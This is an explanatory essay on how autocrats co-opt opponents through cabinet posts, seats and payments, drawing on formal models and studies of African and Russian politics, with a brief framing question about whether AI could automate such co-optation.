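# Authoritarian co-optation of opposition and whether AI could automate it

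## What is co-optation, and how does it differ from reform and repression?

Co-optation is giving challengers benefits or a place in the system in return for ending or softening their opposition, without changing who holds power. Political scientists study it mainly in autocracies, where citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections, although many autocracies hold elections on terms that favour the ruler. In Cameroon, for example, President Paul Biya won the 1992 election with only 40% of the vote, then appointed eight members of the opposition to his cabinet while keeping the presidency himself. In *Democratic Subversion*, a study of presidential elections in Africa, Arriola, DeVaro and Meng (2021) note that Biya could also outspend his rivals with state funds or coerce them, but argue that the appointments did the most to split his opponents in later elections.

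A ruler in that position can instead jail his rivals, drop an unpopular policy, or change the electoral rules so that he might lose the next election. People often use "co-optation" loosely enough to cover some of these, so it helps to know where the term came from.

### Where the idea comes from

The American sociologist Philip Selznick gave the term its modern sense in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He was studying an agency in a democracy, the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US federal government founded in 1933 to build dams, supply electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. The agency prided itself on working through local people, and Selznick found that it did so in two ways. In what he called formal co-optation, ordinary residents sat on committees and in voluntary associations. They made the programme look legitimate and took on some of its administration,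 but had little say over policy. In informal co-optation, the agency quietly let established farm interests, which were strong enough to hurt it, shape its agricultural policy, and so gave them some real power.

Organisations still choose outsiders for much the same reasons, which the entry *co-optation* in a dictionary of sociology lists as élite status, specialist knowledge and the ability to threaten an organisation's essential goals. Selznick's book also had a lasting influence on the study of organisations. According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), it led scholars to examine organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power.

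William Gamson, another American sociologist, studied co-optation from the challengers' side. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he examined 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945. He assessed whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for its constituency, and whether that constituency gained new advantages, meaning what the group was fighting for on its members' behalf. A group that got both had won, and a group that got neither had collapsed. Gamson used "pre-emption" for advantages without acceptance, where the authorities grant the demand but continue to ignore the people who made it. He used "co-optation" for acceptance without advantages. For example, a union leader who becomes deputy labour minister gains a salary and an office, but if the members' wages and rights stay the same, the union has gained nothing in Gamson's sense.

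Holdo and Bengtsson add in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* that accepting co-optation can itself damage challengers. Those who work with the authorities and gain nothing new stop looking credible and independent, and they lose their legitimacy and then their relevance. On this view, the authorities both silence a critic and destroy the trust that made the critic worth listening to.

Autocracies came into the picture more fully with a revival of research on them after 1999. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, pulled that work together into a framework in which autocracies last because of legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation is the process of gaining support, whether through ideology, religion and nationalism or through growth and public order. Repression he defines, following the political scientist Christian Davenport, as actual or threatened physical sanctions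 that impose a cost on a target and deter others. Co-optation is the capacity to tie strategically relevant actors to the regime's elite. It can run through formal channels such as parliaments, parties and elections, or through informal ones such as patronage and corruption. (Selznick's "formal" meant something else, namely a share in the appearance of power. A cabinet post is a formal channel in Gerschewski's sense whether or not the minister decides anything.)

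Gerschewski's framework, as restated in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, assigns each pillar a main audience. Rulers legitimise themselves to control the masses, repress the opposition so that it does not organise, and co-opt potential rivals to hold the elite together. By potential rivals he mainly means generals and businessmen. Biya's eight ministers do not fit this division well because they came from the opposition, and most of the research on buying off challengers concerns people like them. The wider usage, in which a ruler may co-opt an insider, a party leader or a street organiser, is more useful here.

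Gerschewski also admits that no ready-made indicator of co-optation exists, and that researchers rely on the judgement of country experts to measure the informal kind. Cabinet posts and parliamentary seats are publicly recorded, but cash payments and private promises of contracts mostly are not. The quantitative evidence therefore mostly covers posts and seats, and may be of little use for studying the private offers that would be easiest to tailor to one person.

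### The neighbouring terms

Selective co-optation gives benefits such as a ministry, a contract or a payment only to chosen individuals or groups. Nonexclusive co-optation keeps a population content with benefits that nobody can be shut out of, such as public services or broad welfare. Gerschewski would classify the second under legitimation, as "specific support", the backing people give in exchange for having their demands met. The difference in cost and reach matters more than the labels. A ministry ties one politician, and perhaps that politician's followers, to the ruler, while the state has to pay for a health service that serves supporters and opponents alike.

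A cabinet post is valuable because it provides both patronage and rents. Patronage is the handing out of jobs, contracts and favours in return for political loyalty. A rent is income that comes from holding power or office rather than from productive work. According to Arriola and colleagues, a minister can collect rents on government contracts, give public jobs to allies and steer state resources to a home constituency. They think a post makes a better bribe than a single payment because it continues to provide these benefits and lets the minister remain a leader to the people back home.

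A concession is a public step towards meeting a movement's demand, such as withdrawing a bill. Structural reform goes further by changing rules or the distribution of power in a way that removes the grievance or lets citizens enforce its removal.

Repression deters opposition through force, arrest, threats or harassment, whereas co-optation rewards loyalty. The two can overlap. Gerschewski counts the denial of jobs and education among the milder forms of repression, and where the state is the main employer, a single policy can give jobs to critics who behave and deny them to those who do not. The Burmese junta deliberately combined co-optation and repression after 1988. According to an account Gerschewski cites, it gave its officers separate domains to profit from and kept incriminating evidence on them in case they needed disciplining. He expects such methods to reinforce each other, because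 co-opting potential defectors leaves fewer people to lead an opposition and repression makes it harder for those who remain to mobilise anyone.

### Why a few people can matter

Buying eight politicians, or eighty, can hurt a movement with a million sympathisers because of the collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a reform is worth $100 to each of 10,000 workers, and joining a strike costs each of them $5. If they all strike and win, they gain $1 million in total at a cost of $50,000. But a single worker's presence raises the chance of winning by perhaps one in 10,000, so joining gains that worker about one cent for the $5 it costs. Each worker does better by staying at work and hoping that the others strike, since the reform will cover strikers and non-strikers alike.

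Movements overcome this because some people do not calculate in that way, and because organisers change the incentives for everyone else. They raise a strike fund, which lowers the cost of taking part, and build friendships and loyalties that make staying away shameful. They also tell people who else is coming. Under an autocracy that may be their most valuable service, because people hide their real political views for fear of punishment, which is known as preference falsification. A citizen who loathes the government may see only apparent supporters, each of whom may secretly loathe it too and see the same. Gerschewski notes that surveys of political attitudes in autocracies, where they exist at all, are unreliable for this reason.

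A 1978 thought experiment by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how much one person can affect whether others protest. A hundred people are in a square. The first will protest alone, the second will join once one person is protesting, the third once two are, and so on up to the hundredth, who needs to see ninety-nine. All hundred end up protesting. But if the government gives the second person a job worth keeping, he stays at home, and the first protests alone because the third is still waiting for a second protester. The other ninety-nine people feel exactly as they did before, but an observer would conclude that the town was content.

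The example is designed so that losing one person stops the protest. If two people in the crowd had been ready to follow the first protester, losing one of them would have made no difference. Real movements usually have some replacements available, including deputies, rival leaders and people who step forward because somebody else has sold out. Because of the collective action problem, removing a few people can stop a movement, but whether it does depends on how easily others can replace them.

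Opposition party leaders face a similar difficulty. An alliance might beat the incumbent, but each leader has to give something up to build it. Arriola and colleagues argue that patronage appointments make this difficulty worse. They conclude that an incumbent can weaken an opposition that did not start out weak, contrary to a common view of oppositions in new democracies.

### A test for borderline cases

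Three questions sort most cases. Who receives the benefit? Does the measure remove the grievance? Do citizens gain power to enforce the change?

| Measure | Who receives it | Is the grievance removed? | Can citizens enforce it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet post for a rival | One politician and that politician's clients | No | No | Selective co-optation |
| General wage rise | All employees | Only if the grievance was pay | No | Nonexclusive co-optation, or a concession |
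| Withdrawn tax bill | Everyone who would have paid | Yes, for now | No | Concession |
| Free election | All voters | Not by itself | Yes | Structural reform |

A cabinet post is easier to classify than a wage rise, because classifying the rise depends on what people were asking for. If nurses and teachers marched for better pay, a rise is a concession. If the crowd wanted the president to resign, the same rise is an attempt to get people to go home by giving them something else. One cannot classify a measure without knowing the demand, and movements often have several demands at once, so a rise may satisfy some protesters and insult others.

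Withdrawing a tax bill removes the grievance and benefits even people who never protested, but it doesn't guarantee that the bill will stay withdrawn. The ruler can bring it back once the crowds have gone and their organisers are tired or in prison. People disbelieve a promise that its maker can later break without penalty, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

A free election has the opposite profile. It doesn't itself lower taxes or release prisoners, but it lets voters remove a government that refuses to do either. The election must be free to have this effect, and even then it is a reform only if the ruler cannot cancel the next one. Gerschewski's survey of the field includes work by Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski, who argue that autocrats systematically use parliaments, parties and elections to prolong their rule. An election held for that purpose gives seats to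 cooperative opponents and lets the leadership learn which local officials are loyal and competent. On the three questions, it looks much more like the cabinet post.

The question about enforcement is probably the most important of the three, and the hardest to answer at first. A new labour court may become a real check on employers and ministries or fill up with the president's friends, and it can take years to find out which.

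### Coalitions

The test works least well on coalition-building, which is ordinary democratic politics but looks very much like co-optation from outside. For example, a party leader who has campaigned against the prime minister takes a ministry and stops attacking the government. Arriola and colleagues stress that the tactic suits democracies as well as autocracies, because it needs neither coercion nor rule-breaking. Robert Walpole controlled a fractious British parliament in the eighteenth century by handing out offices, some of them to his Tory opponents. Italian governments assembled ad hoc majorities by distributing spoils across the ideological spectrum, a practice called *trasformismo*.

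Some features help distinguish co-optation from an honest coalition. In an honest coalition, the joining party usually gets part of its programme into law, including measures that bear on its supporters' grievance. It can also leave, which may bring down the government, and this gives its voters leverage over the bargain. Biya's ministers had no comparable leverage, because a president who wins his own election does not need their votes to stay in office. Holdo and Bengtsson suggest also looking at whether the partner stays independent. They challenge the assumption that elites always prefer to co-opt. A government that hopes to gain legitimacy from an outside partner should, on their account, want that partner to keep its autonomy, since a partner that has visibly been bought cannot provide that legitimacy.

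Intermediate cases remain hard to classify. A junior partner may win two laws and give up ten. An activist may take a post because she sincerely believes she can do more good inside, and she may be right, or right only for a year. Co-opted groups can also change the institution that brings them in, as Selznick's farm interests did. Co-optation is defined by whether the distribution of power stays as it was, but that is a matter of degree, and the people involved may misjudge it.

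Co-optation has always taken a lot of human work, since somebody has to know which opponents matter, find out what each would accept, and approach them. AI might take over some of that work. If it did so well enough and cheaply enough, a ruler might find it easier to buy off a movement's organisers than to give the movement what it wants.

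## Why would a ruler buy off opponents instead of meeting their demands?

A ruler cannot agree to his own removal and stay in power, though he can still try co-optation as well as repression (Cuttner 2015). But protesters often ask for things he could grant without losing office, such as higher wages, religious schooling or the repeal of a tax. To explain why he might still prefer to pay a few of their leaders, political scientists and economists have built formal models, simplified games in which each player chooses the best response to what the others will do. The models leave out ideology, pride and most of history, but they make it easier to see which assumption a conclusion depends on.

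### What a ruler can offer

In Gandhi and Przeworski's (2006) model, a dictator may need other people's cooperation to generate rents, and he may face a rebellion. How much cooperation he needs depends largely on where his money comes from. A ruler funded by oil can manage with some engineers and guards, while one funded by taxes on farms and factories needs many people to work, invest and declare their income.

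A ruler can make policy concessions to his opponents or share rents with them. They then decide whether to go along with him or fight.

Gandhi and Przeworski conclude that a dictator who needs more cooperation makes larger policy concessions and shares fewer rents. He wants cooperation for the revenue it brings in, and any bribe comes out of that revenue. If he instead gives merchants the commercial law they have been asking for, they have their own reasons to trade and he keeps the revenue from it. Merchants who already have some of the policy they want also need less money to stay on his side.

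When the threat of rebellion grows, the dictator makes larger policy concessions and hands out more spoils. Opponents with a good chance of winning a fight will compare any offer with what they could take by force, so he has to offer them more. Each additional concession or share of spoils probably hurts him more than the one before, since he will give up the policies he cares about most last. He therefore does better to increase both than to rely on one.

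According to Gandhi's account, quoted in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023), King Hussein of Jordan offered the Muslim Brotherhood some influence over educational and religious policy, and the group moved from denouncing the regime on the streets to making its demands in the legislature. This policy concession was more than a bribe, because it gave the Brotherhood part of what it wanted. In Gandhi and Przeworski's model, a ruler can both buy opponents off and meet their demands, and will often do some of each. Neither method gives opponents the power to replace him.

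Gandhi and Przeworski tested their predictions on all dictatorships between 1946 and 1996. They assumed that policy concessions need legislatures and parties. There, opponents can state their demands without appearing to resist, and the ruler can control who takes part. The test is rather indirect, because a dictator can open a parliament and concede nothing. Kim and Gandhi (2010), in *Coopting workers under dictatorship*, applied similar reasoning to labour over the same period and found that dictatorships with legislatures and parties gave workers more benefits and had fewer labour protests. But dictatorships that open parliaments may differ from the rest in other ways that also affect protest.

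### Whose support he needs

*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow, 2003) begins with the supporters a ruler can't do without, called the winning coalition. The larger pool he could draw them from is called the selectorate. In a democracy, the selectorate is everyone who can vote, and the winning coalition is about half of them. In a personal dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a tiny fraction of the selectorate.

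*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) gives a simplified version of selectorate theory. Suppose the government has revenue *R*, the selectorate has *S* members and the winning coalition has *W*. A challenger trying to win over the ruler's supporters can promise each person he needs at most *R*/*W*. But once in power he may replace them with others he prefers, so each has only a *W*/*S* chance of staying in his coalition. His promise is therefore worth *R*/*S* to each of them, and the ruler can keep his supporters loyal by paying them that much each.

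For example, say revenue is $100 million and the selectorate has 100,000 members. If the ruler needs 1,000 supporters, the challenger can promise them $100,000 each, but each supporter has only a one in a hundred chance of collecting it, so the promise is worth $1,000. The ruler can match that for $1 million in total and keep $99 million. If he needs 50,000 supporters, he still pays each of them $1,000, but the total is $50 million.

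Suppose a water system costs $20 million and is worth $1,000 to every resident. A ruler with 1,000 essential supporters would waste money by building it, since he could give them the same benefit with $1 million in cash. A ruler who needs 50,000 supporters would have to spend $50 million in cash, so the water system is much cheaper, and it benefits everyone else too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that rulers with small coalitions rely on private rewards, while rulers with large ones provide public goods.

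A ruler of the first kind who faces a protest about dirty water would rather add the protest's leader to his 1,000 than build the water system. But the theory takes the size of the coalition as given, which makes it harder to apply to protest. A movement that can shut down the capital has in effect increased the number of people whose support the ruler needs, and if the increase is large enough, he should build the system.

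The ruler in this model can buy support cheaply because his supporters can't rely on the challenger's promises. The ruler's own promises are similarly hard to rely on.

### Promises that neither side can trust

In *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Magaloni (2008) uses a short game to show the difficulty. A potential rival decides whether to build an organisation that could challenge the ruler. The ruler then decides whether to pay him, and finally the rival decides whether to rebel.

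If a rival trusts the ruler and doesn't organise, the ruler has no reason to fear him and saves money by not paying him. Potential rivals can foresee this, so even those who would have settled for a job have a reason to organise.

In Magaloni's game, paying a strong rival fails for a different reason. The ruler pays first, and the rival keeps the money whether or not he rebels. Suppose holding office is worth $100 million. The rival's organisation lets him take $10 million of that without a fight. A rebellion would cost him $20 million and have a 40% chance of winning him the full $100 million. He can expect a net $20 million from rebelling and $10 million from staying quiet. If the ruler pays him $15 million, those figures rise to $35 million and $25 million, so he still rebels. A bigger payment wouldn't change his choice, because it would also raise both figures by the same amount.

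This result depends on the ruler paying everything at once. A ministerial salary arrives in instalments, so a minister who rebels loses the rest. But then the minister has to trust the ruler to keep paying, and the ruler has less reason to do so as the minister's old followers drift away. If they stay loyal, the minister can threaten to lead them back onto the streets next year unless he gets more.

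A ruler could give his opponent some real power as security, but the opponent may then use it against him. In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties. Before they had merged their armies as planned, the defence minister turned his troops on the government, and by 1982 he had won. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, uses cases like this to argue that opponents have a commitment problem too, because they can't credibly promise not to use their new strength to demand more. In his model, a ruler may therefore choose to face a revolt now, while he is relatively strong, even though sharing enough power would have prevented it.

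### Why some elites gave away the vote

During the nineteenth century, wealthy elites in several Western countries extended the vote to poorer people, who could then tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elites did this because they feared revolution and the poor would not have believed a promise of any smaller concession.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can carry out a revolution only in some years. Each year the elite sees whether a revolution is possible and decides whether to extend the vote. If it doesn't, it sets the taxes that pay for transfers to the population, and then the poor decide whether to revolt. The elite pays nothing in years when a revolution isn't possible. Once the poor have the vote, however, they set the taxes every year, and the model assumes that the elite can't take the vote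 back.

Suppose the largest transfer the economy can sustain is worth $100 a year to a poor household, and the household values money a year from now at 90% of money today. Under democracy, the household gets the transfer every year, which is worth $1,000 in today's money. Under elite rule, it gets the transfer in a dangerous year and can expect it again only in later dangerous years. If *T* is the transfer, *β* the value of next year's money relative to this year's, and *q* the chance that a year is dangerous, the transfers under elite rule are worth *T* + *βqT*/(1 − *β*).

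The transfers are worth $190 to the household if one year in ten is dangerous, and $910 if nine years in ten are. Suppose a revolution would leave the household $600 better off than a life without transfers. It would then accept the transfers if dangerous years were common, but if they were rare it would revolt unless it got the vote.

So a movement that can threaten the elite all the time is less likely to win the vote, because it can rely on its own strength to keep the transfers coming. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state without real democracy, while Britain and France, whose labour movements were weaker, extended the franchise. (German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers.)

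Inequality also matters, because the poor have more to gain from a revolution when the rich own more. South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in 1949, when the communist regime in China had made revolution look possible, and Taiwan carried out a smaller land reform. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the resulting equality helped delay democracy in both countries for a long time. A ruler can apparently meet a demand generously without sharing power.

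British history partly supports their account. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1831 reform bill after two decades of riots, told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Attempts at further reform failed in the calmer 1850s, when the House of Commons saw no need for it. The 1867 act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, came a year after riots in Hyde Park.

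The act that Grey's government passed in 1832 fits Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model less well. It raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote, and in the model a reform that leaves the poor in the minority has no value as a commitment. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform, and accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too.

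Two of Acemoglu and Robinson's assumptions matter more for understanding co-optation than these historical details. They assume that the elite cannot direct transfers to particular people and that the poor act as a single player. They justify the second assumption by arguing that the poor can deny a share of the revolution's proceeds to anyone who sits it out. The model therefore has no movement leaders for the elite to buy off. If a real movement depends on a few organisers and the elite can pay them separately, doing so may cost the elite much less than giving everyone transfers or the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's result doesn't settle whether paying the organisers would work.

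### Can parties and parliaments make a promise believable?

Extending the vote is a drastic way for a ruler to make people believe him. Several scholars think he can achieve this through parties, legislatures or cabinets instead, giving up less and staying in power.

Magaloni's own solution is a ruling party that controls nominations. An ambitious person accepts a minor office, or none for now, in the hope of a better one later, and so has a stake in the regime's survival. This works only if the party really decides who gets the posts and its members expect it to last. She doubts that a seat in parliament alone is enough, which is her main objection to Gandhi and Przeworski. A dictator can ignore an opposition deputy's demands or take the seat away, and if a deputy can stop him by threatening a riot, that influence comes from the threat rather than the seat. Her solution requires the opponent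 to join the ruling party and vote as its leadership wishes.

The economist Roger Myerson proposed in 2008 that a court or parliament can help a ruler simply by letting his supporters find out how he treats each of them. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with a ruler who needs help from two notables in two successive crises. Suppose that surviving both crises is worth 10 to him and that each notable's loyalty costs 3. If he pays both, he keeps 4. If he cheats one without the other knowing, he pays only 3 and has, say, a 75% chance of surviving with one helper, which gives him 4.5 on average. He would therefore cheat, and notables who expect this have little reason to help him through the first crisis. If they meet in a parliament, each learns what happened to the other, and both can desert a ruler who cheats either of them. This threat of punishment makes paying the better choice for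 him, and because the notables know this, they help him.

But parliament makes no difference to a very weak ruler or a very strong one. If the ruler's chance of surviving with one helper were 60%, cheating would bring him only 3 on average, so he would pay both notables anyway. If that chance were high enough, each notable would back him in the second crisis however he had treated the other, since he would probably survive and reward those who had helped. Knowing about his broken promises would then not help the notables restrain him. Boix and Svolik (2009) similarly argue that institutions help a ruler and his allies share power only while the allies could credibly rebel, and that rulers abandon these institutions when the balance of power shifts markedly in their favour.

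Anne Meng's research on African regimes suggests that many rulers are too strong for such bodies to bind them. Meng and colleagues write that rulers who take office weak have to share power to avoid an early coup. Ahmadou Ahidjo, Cameroon's first president, was one of them. Rulers who start out strong, such as Félix Houphouët-Boigny, who led Côte d'Ivoire to independence, can govern without constraints. Meng also finds that many autocratic ruling parties don't outlive their founder, and a party that depends on one man to exist can't punish him for breaking his word.

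Meng and colleagues describe the general problem as a Catch-22. A ruler whose word nobody trusts may want to make a promise through an institution, but where institutions are weak, people don't trust those either. After Sudan's regime changed in 2019, for instance, the army promised elections within 39 months, but little could hold it to that promise.

Some authoritarian parliaments do influence policy. *Legislatures and Policy Making in Authoritarian Regimes* (Williamson and Magaloni, 2020) introduces studies in which legislators in Russia and China sometimes shaped major policy decisions. But legislators who can amend a bill may still be unable to stop the ruler from breaking a deal.

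Meng and colleagues therefore reserve the term "power sharing" for deals that shift enough power that the ruler would suffer for breaking them, and call the rest "pure spoils transfers". In Saudi Arabia, for example, citizens get lucrative public jobs in return for giving up political organisation, but the jobs give them no means of defending the bargain. Co-optation, as defined earlier, leaves the distribution of power unchanged, so most of it falls under pure spoils transfers. A ruler can make his promises more believable by giving up some power, but the more he gives up, the less the deal counts as co-optation.

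### When buying off opponents makes sense

A ruler who faces no threat has no reason to pay anyone. If he faces a threat that he expects to pass, these theories suggest that he should prefer payments he can stop to a reform he can't reverse. Paine cites the Saudi government's response to the Arab Spring protests of 2011 as an example of such a temporary concession. But the ruler's opponents also expect the threat to pass, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model they accept transfers only if they expect to be able to threaten him again soon. A temporary threat therefore makes them less willing to settle for payment.

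The ruler can get round this by paying a few people in full up front, so that they don't have to trust his promises about next year. This works best on a movement with few leaders and few people who could replace them, since otherwise he may have to pay so many people that granting the demand would be cheaper. Magaloni's game also suggests that money paid at once won't stop a rival who expects to gain more by fighting. The safest person to buy this way is probably someone a movement needs to mobilise but who couldn't seize power alone, which describes a student organiser much better than a general.

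A ruler who buys off a general, or anyone else who has to be paid over many years, needs to make a believable promise to keep paying. A party that has outlasted several leaders can help make that promise believable. The general's own troops can too, though they also pose some risk to the ruler.

All this assumes that the ruler knows whom to pay and how much. Magaloni supposes that he can find a rival's minimum price, the least that person would accept to leave or soften their opposition instead of rebelling. Real rulers have to guess it. If they guess too high, they waste money. If they guess too low, the rival may remain in opposition and be able to show the public an insulting offer. Better information would reduce both mistakes, but it wouldn't convince a rival that the ruler will keep paying.

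## How do government posts and parliamentary seats weaken an opposition?

Arriola and colleagues argue that a president who gives a rival a ministry gains mainly from the effect on his other opponents, rather than from winning over the rival's voters. Once they have seen another opposition leader enter the cabinet, each has a reason to run for president alone and bargain for a post afterwards. A divided opposition is easier to beat, so the president can benefit even if he wins no additional votes.

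### Why a junior partner runs alone

The model has a president and two challengers, who can run separately or form an alliance. In an alliance, one challenger runs for president and the other stands aside in return for a cabinet post if they win. The president is more likely to beat two separate challengers, because they split the votes he doesn't get. After the election, the winner gives a cabinet post to someone from inside or outside his own party.

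The challenger who heads the alliance has no reason to break it up. She is more likely to win with her partner's support, and if she loses to a president who appoints opponents, she gets the post. Her partner gets nothing if the alliance loses, so the partner is the one the president can tempt to leave.

Suppose two opposition candidates would each have a 10% chance of winning the presidency if they ran separately, but an alliance behind one of them would have a 40% chance. The presidency is worth $30 million to the winner, and a cabinet post is worth $10 million. The partner who stands aside gets a cabinet post if the alliance wins, so standing aside is worth $4 million. If the president appoints only members of his own party, running alone is worth $3 million, so the partner stays in the alliance. But if the president has a record of appointing opponents, a partner who runs alone and loses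 to him has a 50% chance of getting a cabinet post. The president wins 80% of the time against separate challengers, so this adds $4 million and makes running alone worth $7 million. The partner then leaves the alliance, and the opposition's chance of unseating the president falls from 40% to 20%.

One vacant post is enough to make both challengers run alone, because each can hope to get it. In a real election, a dozen politicians might hope for the same ministry, so using one post is much cheaper than paying them all. The tactic depends on publicity, because a secret payment might silence the person who received it but would give the others no reason to run alone.

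After winning an election, the president appoints an opponent to divide the opposition at the next one. If there were only one election, he would have no reason to do this. Repeated elections also ease the commitment problem, because challengers can unite against him at the next election if he breaks his promises to them.

A president who appoints an opponent to a government post loses some goodwill in his own party, whose members wanted the post for themselves. If he is almost certain to win anyway, he gains too little from dividing his opponents to justify this loss. The model therefore predicts that weaker presidents will appoint more opponents.

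Opposition politicians in many African countries find a government post hard to turn down because they have to finance their own campaigns. In 18 countries surveyed in 2005 and 2006, about three quarters of voters on average expected politicians to give gifts at election time. A ministry can help a politician meet these expenses. In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi won re-election in 1997 with only 40% of the vote, and in 2001 he brought the opposition leader Raila Odinga into his cabinet. In the 16 months before Odinga joined, his party donated a little over $3,000 a month to *harambees*, mass rallies that Kenyan politicians used to cultivate support. In the 15 months after, it donated more than $5,500 a month, a rise of about 80%.

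Some presidents have run against their own ministers. In Benin in 2001, President Mathieu Kérékou faced Bruno Amoussou, a veteran opposition leader serving in his cabinet. Amoussou came fourth out of 17 candidates and later returned to the cabinet. Before Malawi's 2004 election, defectors from the opposition Malawi Congress Party founded two new parties, and the leaders of both later became ministers.

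### What happened in African elections

Arriola and colleagues tested their argument on presidential elections in 35 sub-Saharan African countries between 1990 and 2016. They checked whether each outgoing government had included a full cabinet minister from a party that had previously competed against the president or his party. About 62% had. They then counted the candidates in the next election and found an average of 8.6.

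Elections that followed such an appointment had about four more candidates than other elections. The difference fell to about two after accounting for party strength, electoral rules, ethnic divisions, national wealth, oil and several other conditions. When the opposition's share of the cabinet was 26 percentage points higher, the next election had about 1.5 more candidates.

As the model predicts, weaker presidents appointed more opponents. Presidents re-elected with 60% of the vote gave opponents about a quarter of cabinet posts, compared with about 15% for those re-elected with nearly 80%. Among presidents with below-average vote shares, those who appointed opponents were more likely to win the next election.

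Ordinary coalition-building probably doesn't explain most of these appointments, because the president already had a legislative majority in 85% of cases. The results were also similar whether or not he had a majority.

Many of these countries hold a second round if no candidate wins a majority in the first. Division can still help the president, who has a strong reason to win in the first round because the opposition can rally behind whoever reaches the second. Under these rules, the opposition won only 7% of elections that ended in the first round and 54% of those that went to a second. Presidents who won in a second round had faced 12.8 candidates on average in the first, compared with 8.6 for presidents who lost.

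In Cameroon's 1992 election, President Biya faced five opposition candidates, whose median vote share was 4%. He kept appointing opponents to government posts after that, and in 2011 he faced 22 opposition candidates, whose median share was below 1%.

These findings are associations. Presidents choose when to appoint opponents, and they may find it easier to recruit from an opposition that is already splintering. Arriola and colleagues tried to rule this out, and their result held when they controlled for the number of candidates in the previous election and when they looked only at countries with weak parties, where the opposition might have splintered anyway. They also calculated that unmeasured differences would have to influence appointments 6.7 times as strongly as all the measured ones to explain away the result. These checks make coincidence less likely, but they are weaker evidence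 of causation than an experiment would be.

The number of candidates is also a crude measure of division, because ten candidates with half a percent each do an opposition less harm than one who takes 15% from its front-runner. The result held when the researchers dropped candidates with less than 0.5% or 1% of the vote, but a count still can't show whether the serious contenders would otherwise have joined forces.

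A president may also do better not to co-opt his most dangerous rival. A strong rival can demand a larger ministry, has a reputation for independence to protect, and could use the post to become more dangerous. Arriola and colleagues therefore expect presidents to prefer weaker opponents, who demand less and pose less of a threat. If so, a ruler won't simply try to co-opt the most influential person first and work down.

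### Do the followers stay at home?

An opposition leader can split the opposition vote just by running in an election. But to stop a protest, a leader who has accepted a post has to get supporters to stay home too, and they may not listen.

Researchers have studied this most closely in Russia, where the Kremlin tolerates several opposition parties. The Moscow Times (2019) described the bargain the Kremlin had for many years with three of them: the Communist Party, the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party and the social democratic A Just Russia. The parties would support important bills, tone down their rhetoric and withdraw candidates the Kremlin didn't want. In return, they got a more or less guaranteed share of the vote and could put their financial backers on their party lists.

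Reuter and Robertson (2015), in *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, compared who held leadership positions in 83 Russian regional legislatures with records of opposition protest. They concluded that these positions help reduce protest because they give opposition leaders opportunities to collect rents, and the leaders demobilise their supporters in exchange. Because this explanation rests on sharing spoils and not on policy concessions, as Williamson and Magaloni point out, it implies that the supporters gain nothing by giving up protest.

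*Reducing Protest Through Elite Co-optation?* (Dollbaum, 2016) tested the same idea on a more serious challenge to the Kremlin. Tens of thousands of Russians protested over evidence of fraud in the December 2011 parliamentary election. Dollbaum gathered data on 481 protests held in 76 regions over the next three months. The study compared the number of leadership posts each party held in a region's legislature with the number of protests it helped to organise there and the number of its recognisable activists who attended.

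| Party | Protests it helped organise | Change in protests for each extra post | Change in visible activists for each extra post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party | 110 | 4% fewer (no clear effect) | 12% more (no clear effect) |
| Liberal Democratic Party | 45 | 50% fewer (borderline) | 78% fewer |
| A Just Russia | 12 | 61% fewer | 62% fewer |

The posts seem to have reduced protest by the two smaller parties, although A Just Russia organised so few protests that its figures are weak evidence. They had no clear effect on protest by the Communists, who organised more protests than the other two parties combined. This contradicts Reuter and Robertson's earlier finding that posts reduced Communist protest.

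In a conference summary with the same title, Dollbaum reports a slightly different result. Posts did affect how many protests the Communists organised. In both versions, posts had little bearing on what rank-and-file members did.

The followers may have been harder to control because local Communist branches are more independent than those of the Liberal Democrats, whose party has a strict hierarchy. Dollbaum favours this explanation but admits that the data can't confirm it, since the parties also differ in other ways. Alternatively, regional leaders may have cared too much about a stolen national election to put their own posts first. Reuter and Robertson did not separate protests about national issues from those about regional ones, which might explain the disagreement. If so, regional posts may keep the opposition quiet in ordinary times but not in a national crisis, when the ruler most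 needs them to.

Keeping the smaller parties away from protests may still have helped the Kremlin. *Getting the opposition together* (Reuter, Armstrong and Robertson, 2020) starts from the widely held view that a united opposition threatens a dictator more than a divided one. If the Communists protest alone, even in large numbers, the government can dismiss them as the usual malcontents more easily than it could dismiss a crowd drawn from every party.

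### Letting some opponents in and shutting others out

A ruler can also divide his opponents by legalising some of them and banning the rest. In *Structuring Conflict in the Arab World* (2005), the political scientist Ellen Lust-Okar argues that this makes the legal opposition afraid to demonstrate. If a legal party calls a protest, a banned group with more radical demands may take it over, and the legal party could then lose its permission to operate.

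In Morocco, legal opposition parties had used economic discontent to press the king for reforms. As the excluded Islamists grew stronger, these parties became less willing to do so, even though the economic crisis continued and people were angrier. In Jordan, where the rules didn't divide the opposition into legal and excluded groups, opponents remained more willing to mobilise.

This differs from the African cases because the legal parties hold back partly out of fear of other opponents. The king doesn't have to give the banned group anything, and the more popular it becomes, the more cautious the legal parties are. Giving every opponent a seat would remove that fear.

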